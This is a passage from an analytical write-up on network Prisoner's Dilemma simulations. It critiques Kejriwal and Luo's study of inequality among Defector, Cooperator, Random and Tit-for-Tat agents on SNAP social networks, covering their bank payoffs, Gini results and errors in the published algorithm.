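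Other researchers later tried to reproduce these figures from the published description. They turned seven unclear or possibly important details into yes-or-no choices and ran all 128 combinations 200 times each, both with and without a maximum age. No combination reproduced the original results when agents had no maximum age. With a maximum age, six combinations gave results that were statistically indistinguishable from the originals, and in all six the agents acted one at a time. One possible reason for the failures is that each agent in the replication played all its neighbours, while in Epstein's description it plays only one.

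The replicators also changed one detail at a time, which gave 64 comparisons for each detail. The table shows how many of these comparisons had a significant change in the number of Cooperators or Defectors.

| Detail changed | No maximum age | Maximum age 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents act one at a time or together | 64 | 64 |
| Dead agents leave immediately or at the end of the cycle | 64 | 64 |
| An agent can die during another agent's turn, or only on its own | 55 | 60 |
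| Method of shuffling the order of turns | 40 | 47 |
| Random number generator | 5 | 2 |

The result in the last row is roughly what chance alone would produce. With 200 runs per version, even small differences can be statistically significant, so the table shows which details affect the results but not how large the effects are.

The effect of the shuffling method is the most surprising, since both methods produce a random order. Epstein's method swaps random pairs of agents, making half as many swaps as there are agents, so about 37% keep their place from one cycle to the next. The alternative swaps each agent with a randomly chosen one earlier in the list, and no agent keeps its place. The methods therefore differ in how often an agent that acts early in one cycle does so again in the next.

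### Details needed to reproduce a simulation

"Agents play their neighbours in random order" leaves most of these choices open. To make a result reproducible, the modeller has to state:

- **Turns:** whether the order of agents or pairs is fixed, shuffled every round or drawn independently each time, and which shuffling method the program uses.
- **Moves:** whether both players choose before either move is known. If not, who moves first, and whether Tit-for-Tat copies the current move or the previous one.
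- **Memory:** whether the program updates records after each game or at the end of the round. If it waits until the end and memory is public, it also needs a rule for which of an agent's several moves becomes its record.
- **Switching:** whether agents change strategy together or one at a time, and whether they compare scores from before or after their neighbours' latest changes.
- **Removal:** when a bankrupt or dead agent stops playing, and whether this can happen during another agent's turn.
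- **Randomness:** the random seeds and the number of runs, because two programs with the same seed but a different order of play will produce different runs.

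## The four agents on real social networks

Kejriwal and Luo ran the four strategies on three real networks: Facebook friends, physicists who had written papers together, and Bitcoin traders. They were studying how unequal the agents would become, so they report a measure of inequality for each run but not which strategy earned the most. Still, the rules of their model are simple enough to estimate what each strategy should earn and check those estimates against the inequality they found.

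### The three networks

All three networks come from the Stanford Network Analysis Project (SNAP), a public collection of network data. SNAP's *Social circles* dataset combines ten "ego networks" from Facebook, each made up of one person, their friends and the links among them. The combined network has 4,039 users and 88,234 friendships. The ten people at the centres have very many neighbours partly because the data collection started from their friend lists.

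SNAP's *General Relativity and Quantum Cosmology collaboration network* links two of its 5,242 authors if they wrote a paper together between January 1993 and April 2003. A paper with ten authors can therefore add as many as 45 links. About a fifth of the authors belong to small groups with no connection to the main part of the network.

Each edge in SNAP's *Bitcoin OTC trust weighted signed network* is one trader's rating of another, from −10 (total distrust) to +10 (total trust). Kejriwal and Luo instead describe each edge as a trade. They also ignored the scores and directions of the ratings, so the negative ratings, about 11% of the total, count as links just like the positive ones.

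Their figures for average degree are too low because they divided the number of edges by the number of nodes. Each edge connects two agents and counts towards the degree of both, so the true means for Facebook and physics are twice their figures. Doubling doesn't work for Bitcoin, because two traders who rate each other produce two ratings but only one undirected edge. In *POLE*, Huang, Silva and Singh (2021) count 21,431 edges among 5,872 traders in an undirected version of this network, which gives a mean degree of 7.3.

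| Network | Nodes | Edges in the data | Reported average degree | True mean degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 4,039 | 88,234 | 21.85 | 43.7 |
| Physics | 5,242 | 14,496 | 2.76 | 5.5 |
| Bitcoin | 5,881 | 35,592 | 6.05 | about 7.3 |

This mistake doesn't affect the simulations, since agents play two games per iteration on average on all three networks.

### The bank and bankruptcy

Every agent starts with a balance of 100 and plays one randomly chosen neighbour on its turn. Tit-for-Tat uses public memory. The program puts the agents in a random order and keeps that order for the whole run. The run ends after 1,000 iterations, or earlier if an iteration leaves every balance unchanged.

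A "bank" outside the network handles the payoffs when both players make the same move:

| Moves | Players | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | Each gains 1 | Pays 2 |
| One defects | The defector takes 3 from the cooperator | Not involved |
| Both defect | Each loses 2 | Collects 4 |

An agent that owes more than its balance pays what it has left. An agent whose balance reaches zero is out for the rest of the run. Kejriwal and Luo tried a bank that starts with nothing, one that starts with 10,000 and one with unlimited money. When both agents cooperate, a limited bank with less than 2 left pays neither of them.

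Agents can therefore gain money overall only through mutual cooperation. With an unlimited bank, two physicists who are connected only to each other and always cooperate will each gain 2 per iteration and end the run with 2,100. If the bank is limited, the total held by the agents and the bank stays constant, so even a population of Cooperators stops gaining when the bank is empty.

Other rules are possible. Kejriwal (2023) introduced an earlier version of the model in *Simulating and Quantifying Inequality in Strategic Agent Networks* and left open whether bankrupt agents should drop out and whether money should enter from outside. The program could also draw edges instead of neighbours, which would make every pair of neighbours equally likely to play.

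### Measuring inequality

The Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality in economics, is the average difference between the balances of two randomly drawn agents, divided by twice the average balance. If x₁ is the lowest of n balances and xₙ the highest, it equals

G = Σ(2i − n − 1)xᵢ / (nΣxᵢ).

Suppose half the agents have 50 and the other half have 150. Two balances drawn at random differ by 100 half the time, so the average difference is 50. Dividing this by 200, twice the average balance, gives a Gini coefficient of 0.25. The coefficient is 0 if everyone has the same balance and close to 1 if one agent in a large network has everything. For comparison, Kejriwal and Luo cite a World Bank estimate of 0.411 for the United States.

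In this example, the coefficient is 0.25 whether the richer half are Cooperators or Defectors. It also stays at 0.25 if everyone loses 90% of their money. The coefficient can be low when all the agents are doing well or when all are nearly bankrupt.

### Seven mixes of strategies

In their first experiment, Kejriwal and Luo placed the strategies at random in seven different mixes. In the baseline, each of the four strategies had 25% of the nodes. The other six mixes kept Random at 25% and moved 12.5% of the nodes from one of the other three strategies to another. Each cell in the table lists the final Gini coefficients for a bank that starts with 0, one that starts with 10,000 and an unlimited one, in that order.

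| Defector, Cooperator, Tit-for-Tat (%) | Facebook | Bitcoin | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25, 25, 25 | 0.17 / 0.18 / 0.12 | 0.04 / 0.07 / 0.19 | 0.18 / 0.19 / 0.15 |
| **12.5, 37.5, 25** | 0.29 / 0.16 / **0.44** | 0.57 / 0.38 / **0.58** | 0.33 / 0.35 / **0.60** |
| **12.5, 25, 37.5** | 0.13 / 0.16 / **0.52** | 0.57 / 0.56 / **0.60** | 0.34 / 0.35 / **0.59** |
| 37.5, 12.5, 25 | 0.09 / 0.08 / 0.07 | 0.09 / 0.09 / 0.11 | 0.11 / 0.11 / 0.22 |
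| 37.5, 25, 12.5 | 0.08 / 0.08 / 0.07 | 0.17 / 0.09 / 0.21 | 0.11 / 0.28 / 0.23 |
| 25, 12.5, 37.5 | 0.35 / 0.17 / 0.12 | 0.07 / 0.07 / 0.11 | 0.24 / 0.19 / 0.15 |
| 25, 37.5, 12.5 | 0.18 / 0.29 / 0.13 | 0.04 / 0.04 / 0.10 | 0.18 / 0.17 / 0.15 |

With an unlimited bank, inequality was far higher in the two mixes with 12.5% Defectors. It rose to a peak, dipped briefly and kept climbing, a pattern Kejriwal and Luo call "runaway inequality". In most other runs it peaked around iteration 100, then fell and levelled off. They point out that anyone who had stopped after 100 or 200 iterations might have seen only the rise and concluded that inequality always grows.

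Kejriwal's earlier runs on the Bitcoin data were similar. With equal shares of the four agents, inequality rose, fell and then slowly rose again. With 12.5% Defectors and 37.5% Tit-for-Tat agents, inequality almost reached 0.6 by the thousandth iteration. These runs are only weak confirmation, since they use the same data and most of the same model.

Chance probably explains many of the smaller differences in the table. A starting fund of 10,000 adds only about 2.5 per Facebook user, compared with a starting balance of 100, so the two limited banks should give almost the same results. But their values differ by more than 0.1 in five of the 21 comparisons, and in one case they are 0.35 and 0.17. The table has only one value per setting and no measure of how much repeated runs vary. The runaway result is more secure, because with an unlimited bank the two mixes with few Defectors are at least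 0.31 above all the others on every network.

Kejriwal and Luo also note that, averaged over the seven mixes, inequality was highest on each network when the bank was unlimited. The two runaway mixes strongly affect these averages. Without them, the unlimited bank has the lowest average on Facebook, 0.10 compared with 0.17 and 0.16 for the limited banks, but still has the highest on the Bitcoin network. Unlimited money therefore doesn't always increase inequality. On the Bitcoin network, the two mixes with few Defectors became very unequal even when money was limited.

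### Why inequality ran away with few Defectors

Kejriwal and Luo say the runaway cases occur because the bank can reward cooperating pairs indefinitely, provided there are enough such pairs. A rough estimate, not part of their study, may explain why 12.5% Defectors is the critical share. The estimate assumes that the bank can always pay, nobody is bankrupt yet, and agents meet each strategy in proportion to its share of the network.

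As calculated earlier, a Cooperator averages 1 a game against Cooperators and Tit-for-Tat agents, −3 against Defectors and −1 against Random agents. Its expected payoff per game is therefore c + f − 3d − q. Since q is 0.25 in all seven mixes, c + f is 0.75 − d, and the payoff simplifies to

0.5 − 4d.

This is zero when 12.5% of the agents are Defectors, as in the two runaway mixes. It is −0.5 at 25% and −1 at 37.5%.

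When Cooperators break even on average, small differences between their neighbourhoods determine which of them get rich. A Cooperator with eight neighbours breaks even if one is a Defector, two are Random and five are Cooperators or Tit-for-Tat agents. If the Defector were a Cooperator instead, the agent would gain 0.5 per game and, at two games per iteration, have 1,100 after 1,000 iterations. If one of the five cooperative neighbours were also a Defector, the agent would lose 0.5 per game and go bankrupt around iteration 100. Because the bank is unlimited, agents with favourable neighbourhoods can keep gaining for the rest of the run.

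Inequality may peak because Cooperators go bankrupt. In the equal mix, the earlier estimate puts the average Cooperator's balance at zero near iteration 100, about when inequality peaks. But with 37.5% Defectors, the balance should reach zero near iteration 50, and Kejriwal and Luo report peaks near 100 there too, so the match in the equal mix may be a coincidence. They suspect that a different starting balance would move the peak, but did not test this. If bankruptcy causes the peak, doubling the starting balance should make it occur roughly twice as late.

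### Estimated earnings of the four strategies

The same assumptions give estimates for the other strategies. The table shows long-run payoffs per game before anyone goes bankrupt. The last column shows what Tit-for-Tat would earn if it kept a separate record for each neighbour.

| Defector, Cooperator, Tit-for-Tat (%) | Defector | Cooperator | Random | Tit-for-Tat, public memory | Tit-for-Tat, separate records |
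|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25, 25, 25 | −0.13 | −0.50 | −0.25 | −0.38 | −0.06 |
| 12.5, 37.5, 25 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| 12.5, 25, 37.5 | −0.13 | 0.00 | 0.03 | −0.05 | 0.31 |
| 37.5, 12.5, 25 | −0.75 | −1.00 | −0.81 | −0.88 | −0.44 |
| 37.5, 25, 12.5 | −0.13 | −1.00 | −0.53 | −0.62 | −0.44 |
| 25, 12.5, 37.5 | −0.75 | −0.50 | −0.53 | −0.65 | −0.06 |
| 25, 37.5, 12.5 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.03 | −0.19 | −0.06 |

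With the public memory used in the study, Tit-for-Tat leads in none of the seven mixes. Defector leads in five, and Random and Cooperator lead in one each. With separate records, Tit-for-Tat would lead in four. A modeller using these simulations could therefore reach opposite conclusions about Tit-for-Tat depending on how it remembers past moves.

Low inequality isn't necessarily a good result. In the table, the two mixes with 37.5% Defectors have some of the lowest Gini coefficients on Facebook, but all four strategies lose money in them.

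Bankruptcies can change the ranking later in a run, so the order at iteration 100 could be very different from the order at iteration 300. In the last mix, Defectors at first gain 0.5 per game, mostly from Cooperators, who have nothing left by about iteration 100. If all the Cooperators then drop out and the other agents remain, Defectors lose about 1 per game.

### Strategies sorted by degree

In the second experiment, Kejriwal and Luo ranked the nodes by degree and divided them into thirds. They randomly chose a quarter of each third to be Random agents and gave the rest of each third a different one of the other three strategies. Each strategy therefore had a quarter of the network, as in the baseline of the first experiment, and only the placement differed.

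The table again gives final Gini coefficients for a bank that starts with 0, a bank that starts with 10,000 and an unlimited bank.

| Top, middle and bottom third by degree | Facebook | Bitcoin | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defector, Cooperator, Tit-for-Tat | 0.14 / 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.04 / 0.04 / 0.04 | 0.23 / 0.20 / 0.43 |
| Defector, Tit-for-Tat, Cooperator | 0.14 / 0.15 / 0.40 | 0.04 / 0.04 / 0.04 | 0.20 / 0.20 / 0.54 |
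| Cooperator, Defector, Tit-for-Tat | 0.22 / 0.21 / 0.53 | 0.40 / 0.40 / 0.70 | 0.36 / 0.24 / 0.65 |
| Cooperator, Tit-for-Tat, Defector | 0.45 / 0.38 / 0.60 | 0.38 / 0.39 / 0.70 | 0.54 / 0.54 / 0.70 |
| Tit-for-Tat, Cooperator, Defector | 0.47 / 0.36 / 0.64 | 0.40 / 0.40 / 0.70 | 0.51 / 0.54 / 0.70 |
| Tit-for-Tat, Defector, Cooperator | 0.32 / 0.29 / 0.53 | 0.32 / 0.29 / 0.53 | 0.24 / 0.27 / 0.48 |

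With an unlimited bank, sorting agents by degree made the Facebook and physics networks much more unequal. When the same mix of strategies was placed at random, inequality ended at 0.12 on Facebook and 0.15 on the physics network, compared with 0.40 to 0.70 for the sorted placements. The share of each strategy is therefore not enough to predict the outcome.

On the Facebook and physics networks, inequality was highest when Defectors had the fewest neighbours. One likely reason is that these Defectors play fewer games, because their neighbours rarely draw them. Cooperators elsewhere in the network then meet Defectors in less than 25% of their games. By the estimate above, these Cooperators gain money if the share falls below 12.5%, and because the bank is unlimited, they can keep gaining until the run ends.

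The Bitcoin network behaved differently when Defectors had the most neighbours. Inequality fell almost to zero, even with an unlimited bank. Kejriwal and Luo suggest that the directed, weighted data could have caused this and say it needs more study. But they removed the directions before the simulation, so direction itself can't have affected the games. The cause must be the network's remaining structure, the program or the way the program measured inequality.

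The last row probably contains a copying error. All three Bitcoin values are identical to the Facebook values, which doesn't happen in any other row. The reported Bitcoin averages include these values, so any error would affect them too.

### Did the measure include bankrupt agents?

A Gini coefficient can't be lower than the share of agents with nothing. If a quarter of the agents have nothing and the others all have the same amount, the coefficient is exactly 0.25, and any inequality among the others raises it. The lowest value in the tables, 0.04, would mean that at most 4% of the traders were bankrupt.

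This is hard to reconcile with the rules. With equal shares and random placement, the average Cooperator would run out of money by iteration 100, according to the estimate. If most Cooperators went bankrupt and stayed bankrupt, the final coefficient would be close to 0.25 or higher, but the reported values for this mix are all between 0.04 and 0.19.

One explanation is that the program left bankrupt agents out of the calculation. Measured inequality would then rise as many agents approached zero and fall when they dropped out, much as it does in the reported curves. Leaving them out can make a large difference. In a star network with a Defector at the centre and four Cooperator neighbours, for example, each Cooperator loses an average of 3.75 units per iteration and is bankrupt after about 27 iterations. The Defector then has all 500 units, and the Gini coefficient is 0.8 for all five agents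 but 0 if bankrupt agents are excluded.

However, Kejriwal and Luo state that they used the balance of every node. Far fewer agents may also have gone bankrupt than the estimate implies, or the program may not have followed the published rules in some other way. We can't tell which explanation is correct without the balances.

### Errors in the published algorithm

The algorithm as printed doesn't match the model that Kejriwal and Luo describe. It calculates each new balance from the agent's balance at the start of the iteration, so a later game in the same iteration overwrites the result of an earlier one. Suppose a Defector with 100 units exploits two Cooperators in one iteration. Each Cooperator loses 3 units, but the Defector ends with 103 instead of 106, so 3 units disappear.

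If the actual program worked this way, only an agent's last game in each iteration would count. Even an agent with a thousand neighbours could gain or lose no more than 3 per iteration, so playing more games would neither help nor hurt it. The estimated time to bankruptcy for Cooperators would also double, to about 200 iterations with 25% Defectors and 100 with 37.5%. A peak near iteration 100 would then fit the mixes with 37.5% Defectors instead of those with 25%, so we can't tell from the timing of the peaks which version produced the results.

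The line for mutual defection has a different error. It adds 2 to the balance of the agent whose turn it is and subtracts 2 from its partner's, while the bank still collects 4. According to the text, both players lose 2, so the plus sign is probably a misprint. If the program had the same error, Defectors would break even on average when they play each other and profit in all seven mixes. The estimate for Cooperators wouldn't change, because they never take part in mutual defection.

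Kejriwal and Luo also say that the order of the nodes made no appreciable difference, but they give no results for this. With public memory, a fixed order can permanently change what two Tit-for-Tat agents earn from each other, as in the example of a four-agent chain. These effects might cancel out when inequality is measured over thousands of agents, but still change how much a strategy or a particular node earns.

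Kejriwal and Luo mention supplementary spreadsheets with the raw data for their figures and tables, which might settle some of these questions. But the figures and tables show only Gini coefficients, so the spreadsheets may not contain any balances. Their institute's publications page lists the study as a 2025 preprint, and there doesn't appear to be a later version that corrects the algorithm or adds results by strategy.

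### What a new run should record

The most important addition would be the balances of each strategy over time, which a single measure of inequality can hide. In *Discontinuous Wealth-Gradient Transition Driving Cooperation* (2026), agents on a network can change strategy. The wealth of those that always cooperate grows exponentially, while those that always defect stay at their starting wealth. The Gini coefficient would show the growing gap but not that the cooperators were the rich ones.

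More cheating can also go with either more or less inequality. In *Mean-field analysis of a random asset exchange model with probabilistic cheaters* (2025), more cheating leads to a higher Gini coefficient. But in Kejriwal and Luo's first experiment, the most unequal mixes had the fewest Defectors. A bank in their model rewards cooperation, so agents who rarely meet a Defector can earn far more than the rest.

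*Individual and collective gains from cooperation and reciprocity* (2026), which also simulates a Prisoner's Dilemma on a network, reports three measures: the average payoff per agent, a Gini coefficient that allows negative payoffs, and the share of agents whose total payoff is below zero. In Kejriwal and Luo's model, the third measure would be the share of agents with a balance below 100. Together, the three measures would distinguish a network where everyone gains equally from one where everyone loses equally.

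To identify the best strategy, a new run would also have to save each agent's degree, number of games and time of bankruptcy. It should report the Gini coefficient with and without bankrupt agents, and the bank's balance in each iteration.

Each setting needs many runs with different random placements. If the runs for partner memory and public memory used the same placements, any consistent difference between them would come from the memory rule. Reusing placements would also work for comparing a fixed order of play with one that changes every iteration.
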